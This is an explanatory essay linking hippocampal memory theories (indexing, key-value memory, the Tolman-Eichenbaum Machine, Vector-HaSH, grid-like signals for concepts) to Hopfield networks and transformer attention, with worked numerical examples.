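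Some of the evidence for a hippocampal index comes from *Evidence for holistic episodic recollection via hippocampal pattern completion*, in which participants learned events made up of a place, a person and an object. When they saw the place and had to recall the person, activity in their neocortex also showed signs of the object. An index would have this effect because it brings back everything it is linked to, but a direct association between the place and the object might have the same effect.

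*Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans* reports single-neuron recordings from 30 people, in which some neurons responded to a particular combination of elements but not to any single element alone. These neurons appeared only in the hippocampus. However, *Concept and location neurons in the human brain* describes other neurons, in the hippocampus and nearby regions, that represent particular items or places. The hippocampus therefore seems to hold some of the contents of memories as well as an index to them.

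### Switching an index on and off

Experiments on mice provide causal evidence. Researchers can label the neurons that are active while a mouse learns to fear a box, and later switch those neurons on or off with light. In work that Goode and colleagues review, activating just 2–3% of the main cells in the dentate gyrus made mice freeze in a box where they had never been shocked. Switching off labelled cells in CA1 made mice freeze less in the box where they had been shocked. Switching these cells off also reduced the reactivation of neurons elsewhere in the brain that had been active during learning, as an index theory predicts.

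These interventions are cruder than natural recall. The labelling lasts for hours, so it also marks cells that were active before and after the shock. The light makes all the labelled cells fire at once, whereas place cells normally fire in rapid sequences. Goode and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody had formally demonstrated how the hippocampus coordinates the rest of the brain in recalling a particular experience.

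The hippocampus may not be the only region that can trigger recall. In another experiment, researchers labelled cells in the retrosplenial cortex, a region closely connected with the hippocampus. Reactivating them produced fear even when the hippocampus was not fully working. Perhaps several regions can act as indexes, or the cortical pattern can complete itself once enough of it is active.

The index and the map may depend on partly different cells. When mice explored a new environment, about half of the main cells in CA1 were place cells, and about a quarter of these carried the label that marks cells for later reactivation. The next day, the labelled cells often fired in different spots, while the other place cells were more stable. But the labelled cells' average firing rates reliably indicated which environment the mouse was in. Tanaka and McHugh (2018), in *The Hippocampal Engram as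 a Memory Index*, argue that this reconciles the index and map theories, because some cells would identify the environment and others the position within it.

### Recall as a weighted sum

The physicist John Hopfield described a simple model of pattern completion in 1982. A Hopfield network has d neurons, each set to +1 or −1, and a memory is one pattern of these values. If the stored patterns x₁, x₂ and so on are the rows of a matrix X, the connections between the neurons are W = XᵀX. To recall a memory, as *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) sets out, the network starts from a cue q and replaces it with sign(Wq). Multiplying this out gives

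Wq = (x₁·q)x₁ + (x₂·q)x₂ + …

The network adds up all its stored patterns, each weighted by its similarity to the cue, and then rounds every neuron to +1 or −1.

For example, suppose a network of eight neurons stores one pattern of eight +1s and another of four +1s followed by four −1s. The cue is the first pattern with its last value flipped to −1. Its dot product is 6 with the first pattern and 2 with the second. The weighted sum is therefore 6 + 2 = 8 for each of the first four neurons and 6 − 2 = 4 for each of the last four. All eight sums are positive, so the network recovers the first pattern.

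When a network stores many patterns, the combined contributions of the wrong ones can outweigh that of the right one. One remedy is to give close matches much more weight than poor ones. The network's energy, which falls during recall, contains a function F of each match, and a steeper F lets the network store more patterns. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020) compares how many random patterns networks with different choices of F can store.

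| Network | F(x) | Patterns it can store |
|---|---|---|
| Hopfield, 1982 | x² | About 0.138d, allowing small errors |
| Krotov and Hopfield, 2016 | xⁿ | Proportional to dⁿ⁻¹ |
| Demircigil and colleagues, 2017 | eˣ | 2^(d/2) |
| Ramsauer and colleagues, 2020 | eˣ, adapted to continuous values | At least proportional to c^((d−1)/4) |

The value of c depends on the settings. The last capacity is a guaranteed minimum, and it is low for small networks. With 20 dimensions and settings that make c about 3.15, it is only about seven patterns.

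Ramsauer and colleagues' network allows patterns and cues to be any vectors. Leaving out constants, its energy is

E(q) = ½ q·q − (1/β) log Σᵢ exp(β xᵢ·q)

where β controls how strongly the best match dominates. The first term curves upwards and the second curves downwards. To lower the energy, one replaces the second term with its tangent at the current q and moves to the minimum of the simplified sum. The tangent never lies below the curve it replaces, so this step cannot raise the true energy. The minimum is at

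q_new = Xᵀ softmax(βXq)

This is the attention formula with the stored patterns as keys, q as the query and β = 1/√d. The only difference is that the network returns a mixture of the keys, whereas a transformer mixes separately computed values.

Suppose there are four stored keys, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, and the query equals the first. The dot products are 1, 0, 0 and 0. At β = 1, the first key gets a weight of e/(e + 3), or 0.475, and the others get 0.175 each. At β = 5, the first key gets 0.98 and the others less than 0.01 each. If the network repeats the update at β = 1, the weight on the first key falls to 0.31 and then 0.27, and the result approaches an equal mixture of all four. At β = 5 it stays at about 0.98, so the memory is stable.

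An attention head can therefore recall one item or blend many. Ramsauer and colleagues found that heads in the first layers of transformers mostly average over all the items, while heads in higher layers mostly average over a subset, so much of what attention does is unlike recalling a single event. A transformer applies each attention layer once, whereas a Hopfield network can repeat its update until it settles, but Ramsauer and colleagues proved that one update is usually enough to retrieve a pattern when the patterns are well separated.

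### One neuron for every memory

The steeper functions are hard to implement in a brain. With F(x) = x³, each connection must join three neurons, but most synapses join two. Krotov and Hopfield (2020), in *Large Associative Memory Problem in Neurobiology and Machine Learning*, solved this by adding a second group of neurons, called memory neurons, to the feature neurons that hold the cue. Each memory neuron connects to every feature neuron, and the strengths of these connections store one pattern.

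During recall, each memory neuron first adds up its inputs, which gives the dot product of its pattern with the cue. The memory neurons then compete, and their activities become softmax weights. Finally, each memory neuron sends its pattern back to the feature neurons in proportion to its activity. If the memory neurons respond much faster than the feature neurons, this circuit carries out a continuous version of Ramsauer and colleagues' update, and therefore of attention.

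A memory neuron works like an index entry because the details of a memory are retrieved through its connections, not contained in its activity. Whittington and colleagues use this circuit in TEM-t, their transformer version of a hippocampal model, and describe it as an instance of indexing theory.

Krotov and Hopfield also point out that every memory needs its own neuron, so the number of memories grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. A hundred feature neurons could in principle distinguish 2⁵⁰ patterns, or about a million billion, but storing them all would take as many memory neurons. Human CA3, they say, has about 2.3 million of its main type of cell. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) similarly notes that, in general, a network can have exponentially many stable states without being able to store that many arbitrary patterns in a fixed number of connections.

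Krotov and Hopfield tentatively suggest that place cells could be memory neurons. They also suggest that the memory neurons are in CA1 and the feature neurons in the entorhinal cortex. They acknowledge that their circuit requires each connection to be equally strong in both directions, which is biologically implausible. One neuron per memory is also hard to reconcile with the experiments on mice, in which the cells that reactivate a memory make up a few per cent of a region.

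### Separating addresses from contents

In a Hopfield network, the pattern one searches with is the same kind of thing as the pattern one gets back. Attention separates the two, and Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, argue that the brain does so as well. They start from a model that Teuvo Kohonen published in 1972. Each memory has a key k and a value v, both row vectors, and the network stores it by adding kᵀv to a matrix M. A query q then retrieves

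qM = (q·k₁)v₁ + (q·k₂)v₂ + …

Replacing these weights with their softmax, after dividing by √d, gives attention.

Keys are used to find memories, and values store their contents. Two lunches with the same friend at the same harbour have similar contents, so accurate values for them should be similar too. But similar keys would make it hard to find one lunch without the other. In a small simulation, Gershman and colleagues trained pairs of two-dimensional keys and values to return the right one of two answers. The keys for the two answers moved to opposite corners of the space, where they were easy to tell apart, while the values moved to the answers.

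Gershman and colleagues propose that the hippocampus and neighbouring regions in the medial temporal lobe store the keys, and the neocortex stores the values. This is close to indexing theory, but it adds the prediction that hippocampal patterns should become more distinct when memories are easy to confuse. Some evidence supports this prediction. When people learned overlapping routes, their hippocampal patterns for the shared stretches gradually diverged until they were less alike than the patterns for different places.

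The hippocampus of a chickadee, a bird that hides food, can have a distinct pattern of activity for each of more than 100 caches, and the pattern returns when the bird retrieves the food. Even caches in the same place can have different patterns, whereas place cells alone could not distinguish them. *Barcode activity in a recurrent network model of the hippocampus* describes these patterns as "barcodes" that could serve as an index.

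If keys are separate from values, a memory can also survive when its key fails to match. In one experiment, people learned where words appeared and later tried to recall the locations. As time passed, they recalled fewer locations, but no less precisely. People often feel that they would recognise an answer they can't recall, and can often tell correctly. Gershman and colleagues explain this as a query matching a key without retrieving the value. Retrieving a small part of the value might produce the same feeling, so this is weaker evidence for separate keys.

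Their simulation of forgetting is less convincing than the evidence from people. They trained a small network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones with 99% accuracy, then trained it to distinguish T-shirts from trousers. Its accuracy on the digits fell to 9%. The network's weights equal a sum of key-value pairs, one for each training step, and strengthening the pairs from the digit task restored its performance on that task. But this requires a record of which pairs came from which task. The final weights contain only the sum, so the network cannot pick out the old pairs.

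Gershman and colleagues call the connections they draw between brains and key-value memory speculative. One test they propose is whether hippocampal patterns that have become less similar can become more similar again, as they should if the change affects only the keys.

### Attention heads and lists of words

Human memory for lists can be compared more directly with trained language models. When people study a list of words and then recall them in any order, recalling one word tends to bring back others from nearby in the list, more often those that came after it than those before. The contextual maintenance and retrieval model, or CMR, explains this with a gradually changing temporal context, as in the models that Howard reviews. Recalling a word also brings back its context, which cues the word's neighbours.

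*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) compares CMR with induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence. In the text "light, cat, table, water, light, cat", an induction head at the second "cat" attends to "table", because "table" followed "cat" the first time, and makes "table" more likely as the next word.

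Induction heads and the context maintenance and retrieval (CMR) model of human memory can both work in two steps: they find where the current word occurred before, then retrieve the word at the next position. Ji-An and colleagues show that CMR's equations can be written as two layers of attention without the softmax, with context serving as the position encoding. But CMR updates its context one word at a time, whereas an ordinary transformer processes positions in parallel. Induction heads can also use a different method, in which an earlier head adds information about the preceding word to each word's key. It is therefore unclear whether large models contain anything like CMR's mechanism.

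The researchers gave 12 models, including GPT-2, several Pythia models and Llama3-8B, a sequence of random tokens twice. They measured how much each head attended to tokens at different distances from the current token's first occurrence, and fitted CMR to the results. For the heads that behaved most like induction heads, CMR's average squared error was between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on how many heads they included. A bell curve with the same number of adjustable parameters had an error of about 1.0.

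This shows that CMR describes the heads' attention well, but part of the resemblance follows from how the researchers chose the heads. An induction head is defined as one that attends to the token after an earlier match, so it necessarily favours what came next. The heads' tendency to attend to other nearby tokens is more informative, because the definition does not require it. The fitted rates of context change were also in a similar range to those for people.

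Ji-An and colleagues then switched off the 10% of heads that CMR fitted best and tested the models on ordinary text. They measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token than the 50th, since a model that uses its context should predict later tokens better. In most models, this improvement shrank more than when they switched off the same number of randomly chosen heads. The heads evidently help the models use context, but Ji-An and colleagues note that this could be due to some property unrelated to human memory. CMR is also mainly a model of behaviour, so the fit is little evidence of how hippocampal neurons produce recall.

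### Exact copies and consolidation

A standard transformer keeps the key and value of every token in its context, so it can retrieve a name from the start of a long document because later text doesn't overwrite it. The keys and values disappear with the context, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The hippocampus has to record an event as it happens, in synapses that already hold other memories, and the resulting memory is incomplete but can last for years.

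Without the softmax, attention can add each token to a matrix like Kohonen's M, which stays the same size however long the text is. Old and new memories then share the same numbers and interfere with one another. In this respect, it is closer to the hippocampus than attention with the softmax is. The fixed size reduces the computation needed for long texts, but the interference prevents exact recall.

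In *The Giant Hippocampus*, Seol (2026) calls the transformer a close functional analogue of the hippocampal formation, not a general-purpose cortex. One reason to doubt this is that transformers and the hippocampus store memories differently. Another is that people with severe hippocampal damage can still talk and understand speech, as Whittington and colleagues point out. If the brain uses something like attention for language, much of it must be outside the hippocampus.

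Software can give a transformer a longer-lasting memory. HippoRAG, a 2024 system inspired by indexing theory, connects in a graph the facts it finds in documents, then follows the links from the names in a question. Its tests measure whether this helps a language model answer questions that require several documents, so they are not evidence about the hippocampus.

Ordinary transformers have no equivalent of consolidation, the process by which memories become more stable and the cortex may come to depend less on the hippocampus. *Engram neurons* describes how an index could contribute to this process during sleep, by reactivating the cortical neurons that took part in an event and so strengthening the connections between them. Training stores lasting knowledge in a transformer's weights, but a conversation normally leaves those weights unchanged.

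Memories can also lose detail over time. In an experiment that Gershman and colleagues describe, rats shocked in one box froze only in that box a day later, but a week later they froze in a different box too. Briefly returning them to the first box made their fear specific again, unless they had hippocampal damage. The detail was apparently still stored, but the rats needed the hippocampus to retrieve it.

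Researchers disagree about whether old memories eventually become independent of the hippocampus. *Competitive Trace Theory* discusses an experiment in which briefly switching off CA1 cells blocked recall of memories several weeks old. Recall survived when the cells stayed off for longer, perhaps because other regions had taken over. In people, *An Enduring Role for Hippocampal Pattern Completion* found that after 24 hours, pattern completion in the hippocampus still accompanied the return of cortical activity, but some of that activity now returned without it.

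## A model of the hippocampal formation rewritten as a transformer

Retrieving a memory by matching works only if the cue leads to the right address. A rat that returns to a feeding spot by an unfamiliar path has to compute the same address as last time, even though its movements were different. The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, or TEM, computes these addresses by adding up movements. It is named after Tolman and after Howard Eichenbaum, who studied how the hippocampus relates memories. With a few simplifications, TEM's memory does the same arithmetic as attention.

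### Learning what different worlds share

In *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine* (2020), Whittington, Muller and colleagues trained a network on walks through many small worlds. The square worlds had 64 to 121 places, each with a randomly chosen object. At each step, the network received the current object and the next move, but no map of the world, and had to predict the object it would find next.

Suppose a walk around a block passes a motorbike, a book, a table and a chair, and the fourth move returns to the start. The network can predict the motorbike only if it has learned that the four moves cancel out. It cannot make this prediction from the objects, because neighbouring objects have no more in common than distant ones, and only the effects of the moves stay the same when the next world rearranges the objects. The kind of statistics that put the months in order in word vectors would therefore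 not help.

A learner that knows these effects needs much less exploration. In one example with 42 links between neighbouring places, an 18-step walk visits every place, and the learner can infer the links it did not use. After training on enough worlds, TEM could predict the object at a place on its second visit there, even when it arrived from a new direction.

TEM has three kinds of code. The location code g represents where the walker is in the layout, and the sensory code x represents what is there. Whittington and colleagues assign g to the medial entorhinal cortex, where grid cells are common, and x to the lateral entorhinal cortex. The third code, p, belongs to the hippocampus and has one entry for every pairing of an entry in g with an entry in x. That entry is the product of the two, so a hippocampal cell is active only when both of its inputs are.

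When the walker makes a move a, TEM updates the location code:

g_new = σ(gW)

Here W is a learned matrix specific to that move, and σ is a nonlinear function. This is path integration, but it can also follow non-spatial relations. For example, "uncle" should change g in the same way as "father" followed by "brother".

The move matrices change slowly during training and are the same in every world. The memory of what is where has to form quickly and is different in each world. TEM stores it by strengthening the connections between hippocampal cells that are active together. Leaving out some refinements, the connections are

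M = Σᵢ pᵢᵀpᵢ

where pᵢ is the code for the i-th remembered combination of place and object. To make a prediction, TEM updates g for the move and uses it as a cue to retrieve the object stored with that location. It can also use an object as the cue and retrieve the location, which helps correct the errors that build up during path integration.

For this to work, g must have a different value at each place and return to that value whenever the walker comes back, whatever the route. Whittington and colleagues did not otherwise specify what g should look like.

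### Cells in the trained model

Many of the location cells TEM learned resemble grid cells, with several spacings and shifted copies of the same lattice. Others resemble band cells, which fire in parallel stripes across the floor. Both kinds kept their patterns from one world to the next, whereas the model's hippocampal cells had place-like fields that moved between worlds.

Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, explain why a lattice suits path integration. If each place had its own cell, the active cell and the latest movement would determine which cell should fire next, but a large space would need very many cells. Cells with several irregularly placed fields could represent more places, but the brain would have to learn a separate update for each combination. Grid cells with the same spacing are shifted copies of one another, so the same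 step north from any of a cell's fields always leads to the same next cell. Researchers dispute whether networks such as TEM explain why real grid cells exist.

The cells TEM learned also depended on how the simulated animal moved. When the animal preferred to stay near walls, TEM developed cells resembling border cells. When the animal tended to approach objects, some location cells fired at a fixed distance and direction from any object, as certain entorhinal cells do in rodents.

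In a less obviously spatial task, mice ran around a track and received a reward every fourth lap. Some of their hippocampal cells fired at one spot on only one of the four laps. TEM learned similar cells when trained on an equivalent loop. In a new environment, these cells in both the mice and the model tended to fire at a different spot on the track but on the same lap. TEM also predicts that entorhinal cells distinguish the laps. The experiment had not tested this because it recorded only from the hippocampus.

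These matches support the idea that the hippocampus combines a reusable code for structure with the particulars of each place, but they are not evidence for the details of the circuit. Whittington and colleagues acknowledge that TEM leaves out many known properties of the hippocampal formation and is not biophysically realistic.

### From TEM's memory to attention

In their 2021 paper, Whittington and colleagues showed that TEM's memory retrieval closely resembles attention. The derivation starts with a walker that knows its location g but not what it will find there. TEM forms a cue q by pairing g with every possible entry of the sensory code, giving each entry equal weight. Passing the cue through the connections gives

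qM = Σᵢ (q·pᵢ)pᵢ

As in a Hopfield network, each stored memory is weighted by its match with the cue.

Each entry of pᵢ is an entry of the remembered location gᵢ times an entry of the remembered object xᵢ. If s(v) stands for the sum of the entries of a vector v, the match between the cue and a memory becomes

q·pᵢ = s(xᵢ)(g·gᵢ)

The comparison therefore depends on the similarity between the present and remembered locations, apart from a scaling factor for each object.

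To recover the object, TEM adds up the entries of the retrieved code that involve the same sensory entry. This turns each pᵢ into s(gᵢ)xᵢ, so the retrieved object is

x_retrieved = Σᵢ s(gᵢ)s(xᵢ)(g·gᵢ)xᵢ

If s(gᵢ)s(xᵢ) is the same number α for every memory, and the remembered locations and objects are the rows of matrices G and X, this simplifies to

x_retrieved = αgGᵀX

With the location codes as queries and keys and the objects as values, attention would give softmax(gGᵀ/√d)X.

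The derivation assumes that TEM retrieves a memory in a single step, whereas the full model can repeat the step until the result settles. It also leaves out the nonlinear function that TEM applies at each step. Finally, it assumes that α is constant. Whittington and colleagues expect training to make this roughly true, because TEM would otherwise retrieve some memories more readily than others. The assumption holds for objects if every object's code has the same total, but location codes could have different totals.

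The formula for M is also simplified, since the original TEM mainly stores the part of each experience that it failed to predict, so that frequent visits to a place do not make its memory too strong. Even with all these assumptions, the softmax is missing, so the two models correspond closely but have not been proven identical.

### Returning to the cat

A walker sees a cat and goes north to a dog, east to a frog, south to a pig and then west. A location code with four numbers is enough to predict what the walker will see next. The first two numbers form an arrow that turns by 90° when the walker goes east and turns back when the walker goes west. The other two do the same for north and south. Both arrows start at (1, 0), and one step east or north turns the matching arrow to (0, 1).

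After the last move, the code is (1, 0, 1, 0) again. The table compares it with the code stored for each object. The last two columns show how much each memory contributes with TEM's linear weighting and with a softmax of the dot products multiplied by 3.

| Object | Stored location code | Dot product with current code | Linear weight | Softmax weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
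| Dog | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Frog | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | less than 0.01 |
| Pig | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The walker has never gone west from the pig, so no stored sequence contains the answer. Both methods favour the cat, but the linear one mixes in much more of the dog and the pig. TEM would normally reduce this mixing by applying its nonlinear function and repeating the retrieval.

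This code repeats every four squares, so a larger world would need more arrows that turn by smaller angles. Each number rises and falls in stripes across the floor, as a band cell's activity does. The example uses a code chosen by hand, whereas TEM has to learn one from its prediction errors.

### Three changes to a transformer

Whittington and colleagues built a transformer version of the model, TEM-t, by making three changes to the usual design:

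1. Queries and keys depend only on the position encodings, and both use the same learned matrix. Values depend only on the observations.
2. The query comes from the present position, while the keys and values come only from earlier steps. The network cannot look up something it has not yet seen.
3. A learned matrix for each move computes the next position encoding from the last one, as in TEM's update of g. The encoding therefore represents a location instead of counting steps.

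The second change is small, because models that write text already ignore later tokens. The third lets the walker return to an earlier position encoding.

TEM-t also needs mechanisms that an ordinary transformer lacks. It stores a new memory only if it has none for the same combination of place and object. To correct drift, it uses a second kind of retrieval, which searches by object and returns a location. It also multiplies the scores in the softmax by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of memories, so that a good match still stands out when there are many memories.

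After training, some of TEM-t's position encodings resembled grid cells and others band cells. The grid-like patterns appeared with two activation functions, and also in worlds where each place had six neighbours instead of four. The published maps of individual cells show only a selection of the active cells with positive grid scores, so they are evidence that such cells exist but not of how common they are.

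TEM-t learned from far fewer samples than TEM and took less time per training step. Whittington and colleagues stopped training TEM-t after 20,000 updates, while TEM can need up to 50,000. However, they say the comparison is not fair because they had not optimised the original TEM code for speed. They also report that TEM-t can handle much larger problems, but do not show those results.

### Place cells that remap too freely

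TEM-t could run in a brain using the circuit of feature and memory neurons described by Krotov and Hopfield. When Whittington and colleagues used this circuit, the memory neurons fired in small areas, much like place cells. This is less surprising than the grid-like encodings, because the softmax suppresses all but the best matches. If nearby places have similar codes and distant ones do not, the memory neurons will have place-like fields.

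The circuit also needs fewer extra neurons to add another brain region. If g and x have 100 entries each, TEM needs 10,000 hippocampal cells to represent every pairing, and a third region with 100 entries would raise that to a million. TEM-t would need only 100 more feature neurons, because a single memory neuron can link all three parts of a memory.

In a new world, TEM-t's memory neurons remap at random. Simultaneous recordings from place cells and grid cells suggest that real place cells do not remap randomly, even though they appear to. A grid cell fires at many spots, so a place cell's firing location can move a long way and still be where the same grid cell is active.

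In their 2020 paper, Whittington and colleagues tested this with recordings from seven rats in two different boxes and four mice in a real and a virtual box. For each pair of a place cell and a grid cell, they measured the grid cell's firing rate at the centre of the place field, and correlated these rates between the two environments. Random remapping should give a correlation near zero. They found correlations of 0.32 for 115 pairs in the rats and 0.27 for 64 pairs in the mice, both significantly higher than with shuffled place fields.

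These correlations are modest and come from few animals. But a place cell that receives input from several groups of grid cells, each with a different spacing, cannot stay perfectly aligned with any one group. TEM's cells had a correlation of 0.31. Each of its hippocampal cells multiplies the activity of a particular location cell by that of a sensory cell, which ties it to that location cell, whereas TEM-t's memory neurons are not tied to location cells in this way.

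To fix this, Whittington and colleagues suggest that some of the feature neurons are also in the hippocampus. The feature neurons that receive the location code would keep their relationship with grid cells, while the memory neurons would remap at random, so a recording from both kinds would show a partial relationship. They did not simulate this, and a weak correlation across all cells could come from either a mixture of two populations or a single population weakly related to grid cells. Recording the same cells in many environments could distinguish the two, because in a mixture the same cells should keep their relationship with grid cells each time.

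### What ordinary position encodings do

Whittington and colleagues base their comparison on the mathematical connection between a modified transformer, TEM-t, and a model of the hippocampal formation, not on the resemblance between TEM-t's cells and those in the brain. This connection does not show that standard language models contain grid cells, because those models' position encodings do not depend on movement.

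Many language models use rotary position encoding, which rotates parts of each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position in the text. In the walk past the cat, "north", "south" and "dog" would each advance this rotation by the same amount. When the walker returned to the cat, the encoding would represent a later point in the text rather than a return to the start.

In *MapFormer*, Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) tested how much this matters. Their networks learn how far each token should turn the position encoding. After training, moves turned the encoding, opposite moves cancelled out, and objects left it almost unchanged. On a task like TEM's, these networks predicted 99% to 100% of the objects correctly. Transformers with ordinary rotary encodings got 33%, whether they had one, two or four layers. On sequences twice as long in larger worlds, the MapFormer networks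 got 96% to 99% and the ordinary transformers got 28% to 29%.

MapFormer can also compute all its positions in parallel, because rotations about the same axis combine by adding their angles. TEM-t has to compute its positions one step at a time. MapFormer learns which tokens are moves, whereas TEM and TEM-t receive moves and objects separately.

Standard transformers can track a location, despite their poor scores here. The foraging version of GPT-2 did, though its position encodings only number the tokens, so it had to compute coordinates in its activations from the directions in the text. TEM-t's grid-like encodings don't show what form such coordinates take.

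Position encodings in image models represent space but not movement. In a common design, half of the rotations depend on a patch's horizontal position in the image and half on its vertical position. Chu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural strategy of cognitive map representation informs position encoding in visual transformer* that this resembles two sets of band cells. In their simulations, 225 neurons arranged as band circuits tracked movement about as accurately as 900 arranged as grid circuits. But networks trained to preserve straight-line distances developed grid-like cells.

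Because the position of each patch in an image is already known, Chu and colleagues expected a grid-like code to suit an image model better. They replaced the two axes with three set 120° apart and rotated this arrangement from one attention head to the next. This made the encoding much less dependent on direction and improved recognition on five image datasets. The result shows that an idea from neuroscience can be useful in a transformer. But engineers designed both the bands and the grids, so in neither case did a transformer arrive at the brain's solution by itself.

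For language, Whittington and colleagues suggest position encodings that reflect grammar instead of word order. A model would then have to infer a word's place in the sentence's structure as it reads, much as TEM infers a location from moves. They did not test this idea.

### A scaffold that does not learn the map

TEM learns its location code from experience. In *Episodic and associative memory from spatial scaffolds in the hippocampus*, Chandra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) propose that the brain has most of this code in place before it forms any particular memory. In their model, Vector-HaSH, the grid cells have fixed patterns and send signals to the hippocampus through fixed random connections. The return connections are learned once, early in life. After that, only the connections between the hippocampus and the sensory areas store new memories.

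A few grid cells can provide many addresses. Suppose the firing patterns of three groups repeat every 3, 4 and 5 steps in each direction. The groups need 9, 16 and 25 cells, or 50 in all, but their activity can combine in 9 × 16 × 25 = 3,600 ways. The loop through the hippocampus makes each combination stable, so a noisy version settles back to the correct one. Storing a new experience then only requires attaching it to one of these addresses.

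This separation changes what happens when memory fills up. In a Hopfield network, adding too many patterns makes even the old ones irretrievable. Vector-HaSH recalls patterns perfectly until their number reaches the number of hippocampal cells. Beyond that, each memory loses detail, but the model still finds the right address. After learning 11 rooms one after another, it could still use landmarks in the earlier rooms to find its location, though it recalled those landmarks in less detail.

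The advantage is even greater for sequences. An older kind of network has to reconstruct the whole next pattern from the present one, and errors soon accumulate. Vector-HaSH has to store only a two-dimensional movement from one address to the next. In simulations, it retraced a sequence of 14,000 addresses, whereas a Hopfield network adapted for sequences failed after about 50 steps. Chandra and colleagues use the same idea to explain memory palaces, in which people remember a list by imagining its items along a familiar route.

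Vector-HaSH also accounts for the relationship between place and grid cells during remapping. Each room starts at a random grid address, so place fields move. But the connections from grid cells to place cells stay the same, so a place cell tends to fire where the same grid cells are active.

TEM and Vector-HaSH both keep locations separate from their contents, and both can predict landmarks along a new route. They differ in where the location code comes from. Chandra and colleagues object that models like TEM derive their codes from the environments they explore and need sensory input to represent a new environment. Vector-HaSH has grid patterns as soon as it starts moving through a room. The objection applies mainly to training, because a trained TEM reuses its location code in new environments.

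TEM has an advantage over Vector-HaSH with structures that are unlike a plane. On Vector-HaSH's grid scaffold, two fixed movements lead to the same address in either order, just as north then east leads to the same place as east then north. Order matters in family relations, since a father's brother is an uncle but a brother's father is normally one's own father. Vector-HaSH can store a family's members at a series of addresses, but fixed movements between those addresses cannot capture these rules. TEM can learn a different matrix for each relation, and the product of matrices can depend on their order.

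Chandra and colleagues list several findings that would count against their model, such as memory for events staying intact after damage to grid cells, or the connections from grid cells to the hippocampus changing faster than those in the other direction. A later version of the model, in *Slow synaptic plasticity from the hippocampus underlies gradual mapping and fragmentation* (2025), adds a second, slower kind of learning to explain why grid cells map a new space gradually.

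### Hippoformer

TEM and TEM-t are both hard to scale, because TEM has to represent every product of a location entry and a sensory entry, while TEM-t has to keep its past experiences available for attention. *Hippoformer* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces mm-TEM, which replaces both kinds of memory with a small neural network that learns to link locations with observations during the walk. The model still updates a location code from movements and corrects it using observations.

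Grid-like patterns also appeared in mm-TEM, and their spacing depended on how often the memory was updated. This might explain why grid spacing varies in the entorhinal cortex, though the model's update frequency may not correspond to anything there.

Hippoformer combines mm-TEM with a transformer that attends only to recent inputs. The transformer keeps an exact record of the last few steps, while mm-TEM holds a compressed, spatially organised memory of earlier ones. Li and colleagues found that the combination generalised better than the comparison models on prediction tasks in two- and three-dimensional worlds. This arrangement is almost the reverse of TEM-t's, in which attention serves as the hippocampal memory.

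## Maps of concepts in the hippocampus and in language models

TEM treats a step from "father" to "brother" like a step across a floor, and many neuroscientists suspect that the hippocampal formation does too. In 2018, Timothy Behrens and colleagues argued that it organises many kinds of knowledge, not only knowledge of space, and Jacob Bellmund and three co-authors argued that the brain represents concepts with the circuits it uses for places. One of those co-authors, the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, had long described concepts as regions in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as size or colour. Nautilus' *New Evidence for the Strange Geometry of Thought* (2019) gives the example of friends arranged by height, humour or income. Which friends are close together in the arrangement depends on which quality matters at the moment.

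### Birds with longer necks

Alexandra Constantinescu, Jill O'Reilly and Behrens tested this idea in 2016 with pictures of birds that differed only in the lengths of their necks and legs. Each bird is a point on a plane whose axes are these two lengths, and a bird that changes shape moves across the plane. It moves at 45° to the leg axis if its neck and legs grow at the same rate, and at about 63° if its neck grows twice as fast.

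As *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space* describes the task, participants first learned which birds went with which Christmas symbols. In the scanner, they watched a bird change shape for one second, imagined the change continuing for four more seconds, and chose the symbol they would have reached.

The scanner used functional MRI (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen over small volumes of brain, each with a vast number of neurons. It can't show where a single cell fires, so researchers look for an effect of direction instead. A grid cell's lattice looks the same after a turn of 60°, and neighbouring grid cells share its orientation. If these cells affect the signal, it might rise and fall six times as the direction of movement goes through a full circle. To test for this, researchers fit

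signal = b₀ + b₁ cos 6θ + b₂ sin 6θ

where θ is the direction of movement. The weights b₁ and b₂ give the orientation φ of the supposed lattice, which is one sixth of the angle of the point (b₁, b₂).

Noise alone will produce some value for the orientation φ, so the value from one part of the data has to predict the signal in another part. There, the signal should vary with movement direction θ as cos 6(θ − φ). If φ is 10°, the signal should be high for movements at 10°, 70° and 130°, and low at 40° and 100°. *Mental search of concepts is supported by egocentric vector representations* uses another method, which checks whether movements a multiple of 60° apart produce more similar patterns of activity than other pairs of movements do.

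Constantinescu and colleagues found the six-fold signal in the entorhinal cortex, the medial prefrontal cortex and several other regions. Its orientation was consistent between sessions more than a week apart. Nautilus quotes their warning that "the coarse nature of the fMRI signal urges caution" about what individual neurons do.

A six-fold signal is also uncertain evidence of grid cells. If shifted copies of a lattice cover a plane evenly, their combined firing is the same everywhere, so it does not depend on direction. Grid cells can produce a six-fold signal only if they have some additional property, such as a preference for movement along the lattice's axes or a tendency to fire less when their fields follow one another quickly. Other cells that prefer six directions could also produce the signal.

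Many of the regions with this signal are also outside the entorhinal cortex. *Are Grid-Like Representations a Component of All Perception and Cognition?* points out that the evidence for grid codes in higher cortical regions comes only from human fMRI. It adds that the tasks involve very few features, so the results may not extend to less constrained thinking.

### People, feelings and tones

In 2021, Seongmin Park, Douglas Miller and Erie Boorman reported a six-fold signal for a social hierarchy. Participants separately learned how a group of people ranked in competence and in popularity. When they later compared people on both qualities, the signal in the entorhinal and medial prefrontal cortex depended on the direction from one person to another in a space with competence and popularity as its axes. Nobody had shown them this space, so they must have combined the rankings themselves.

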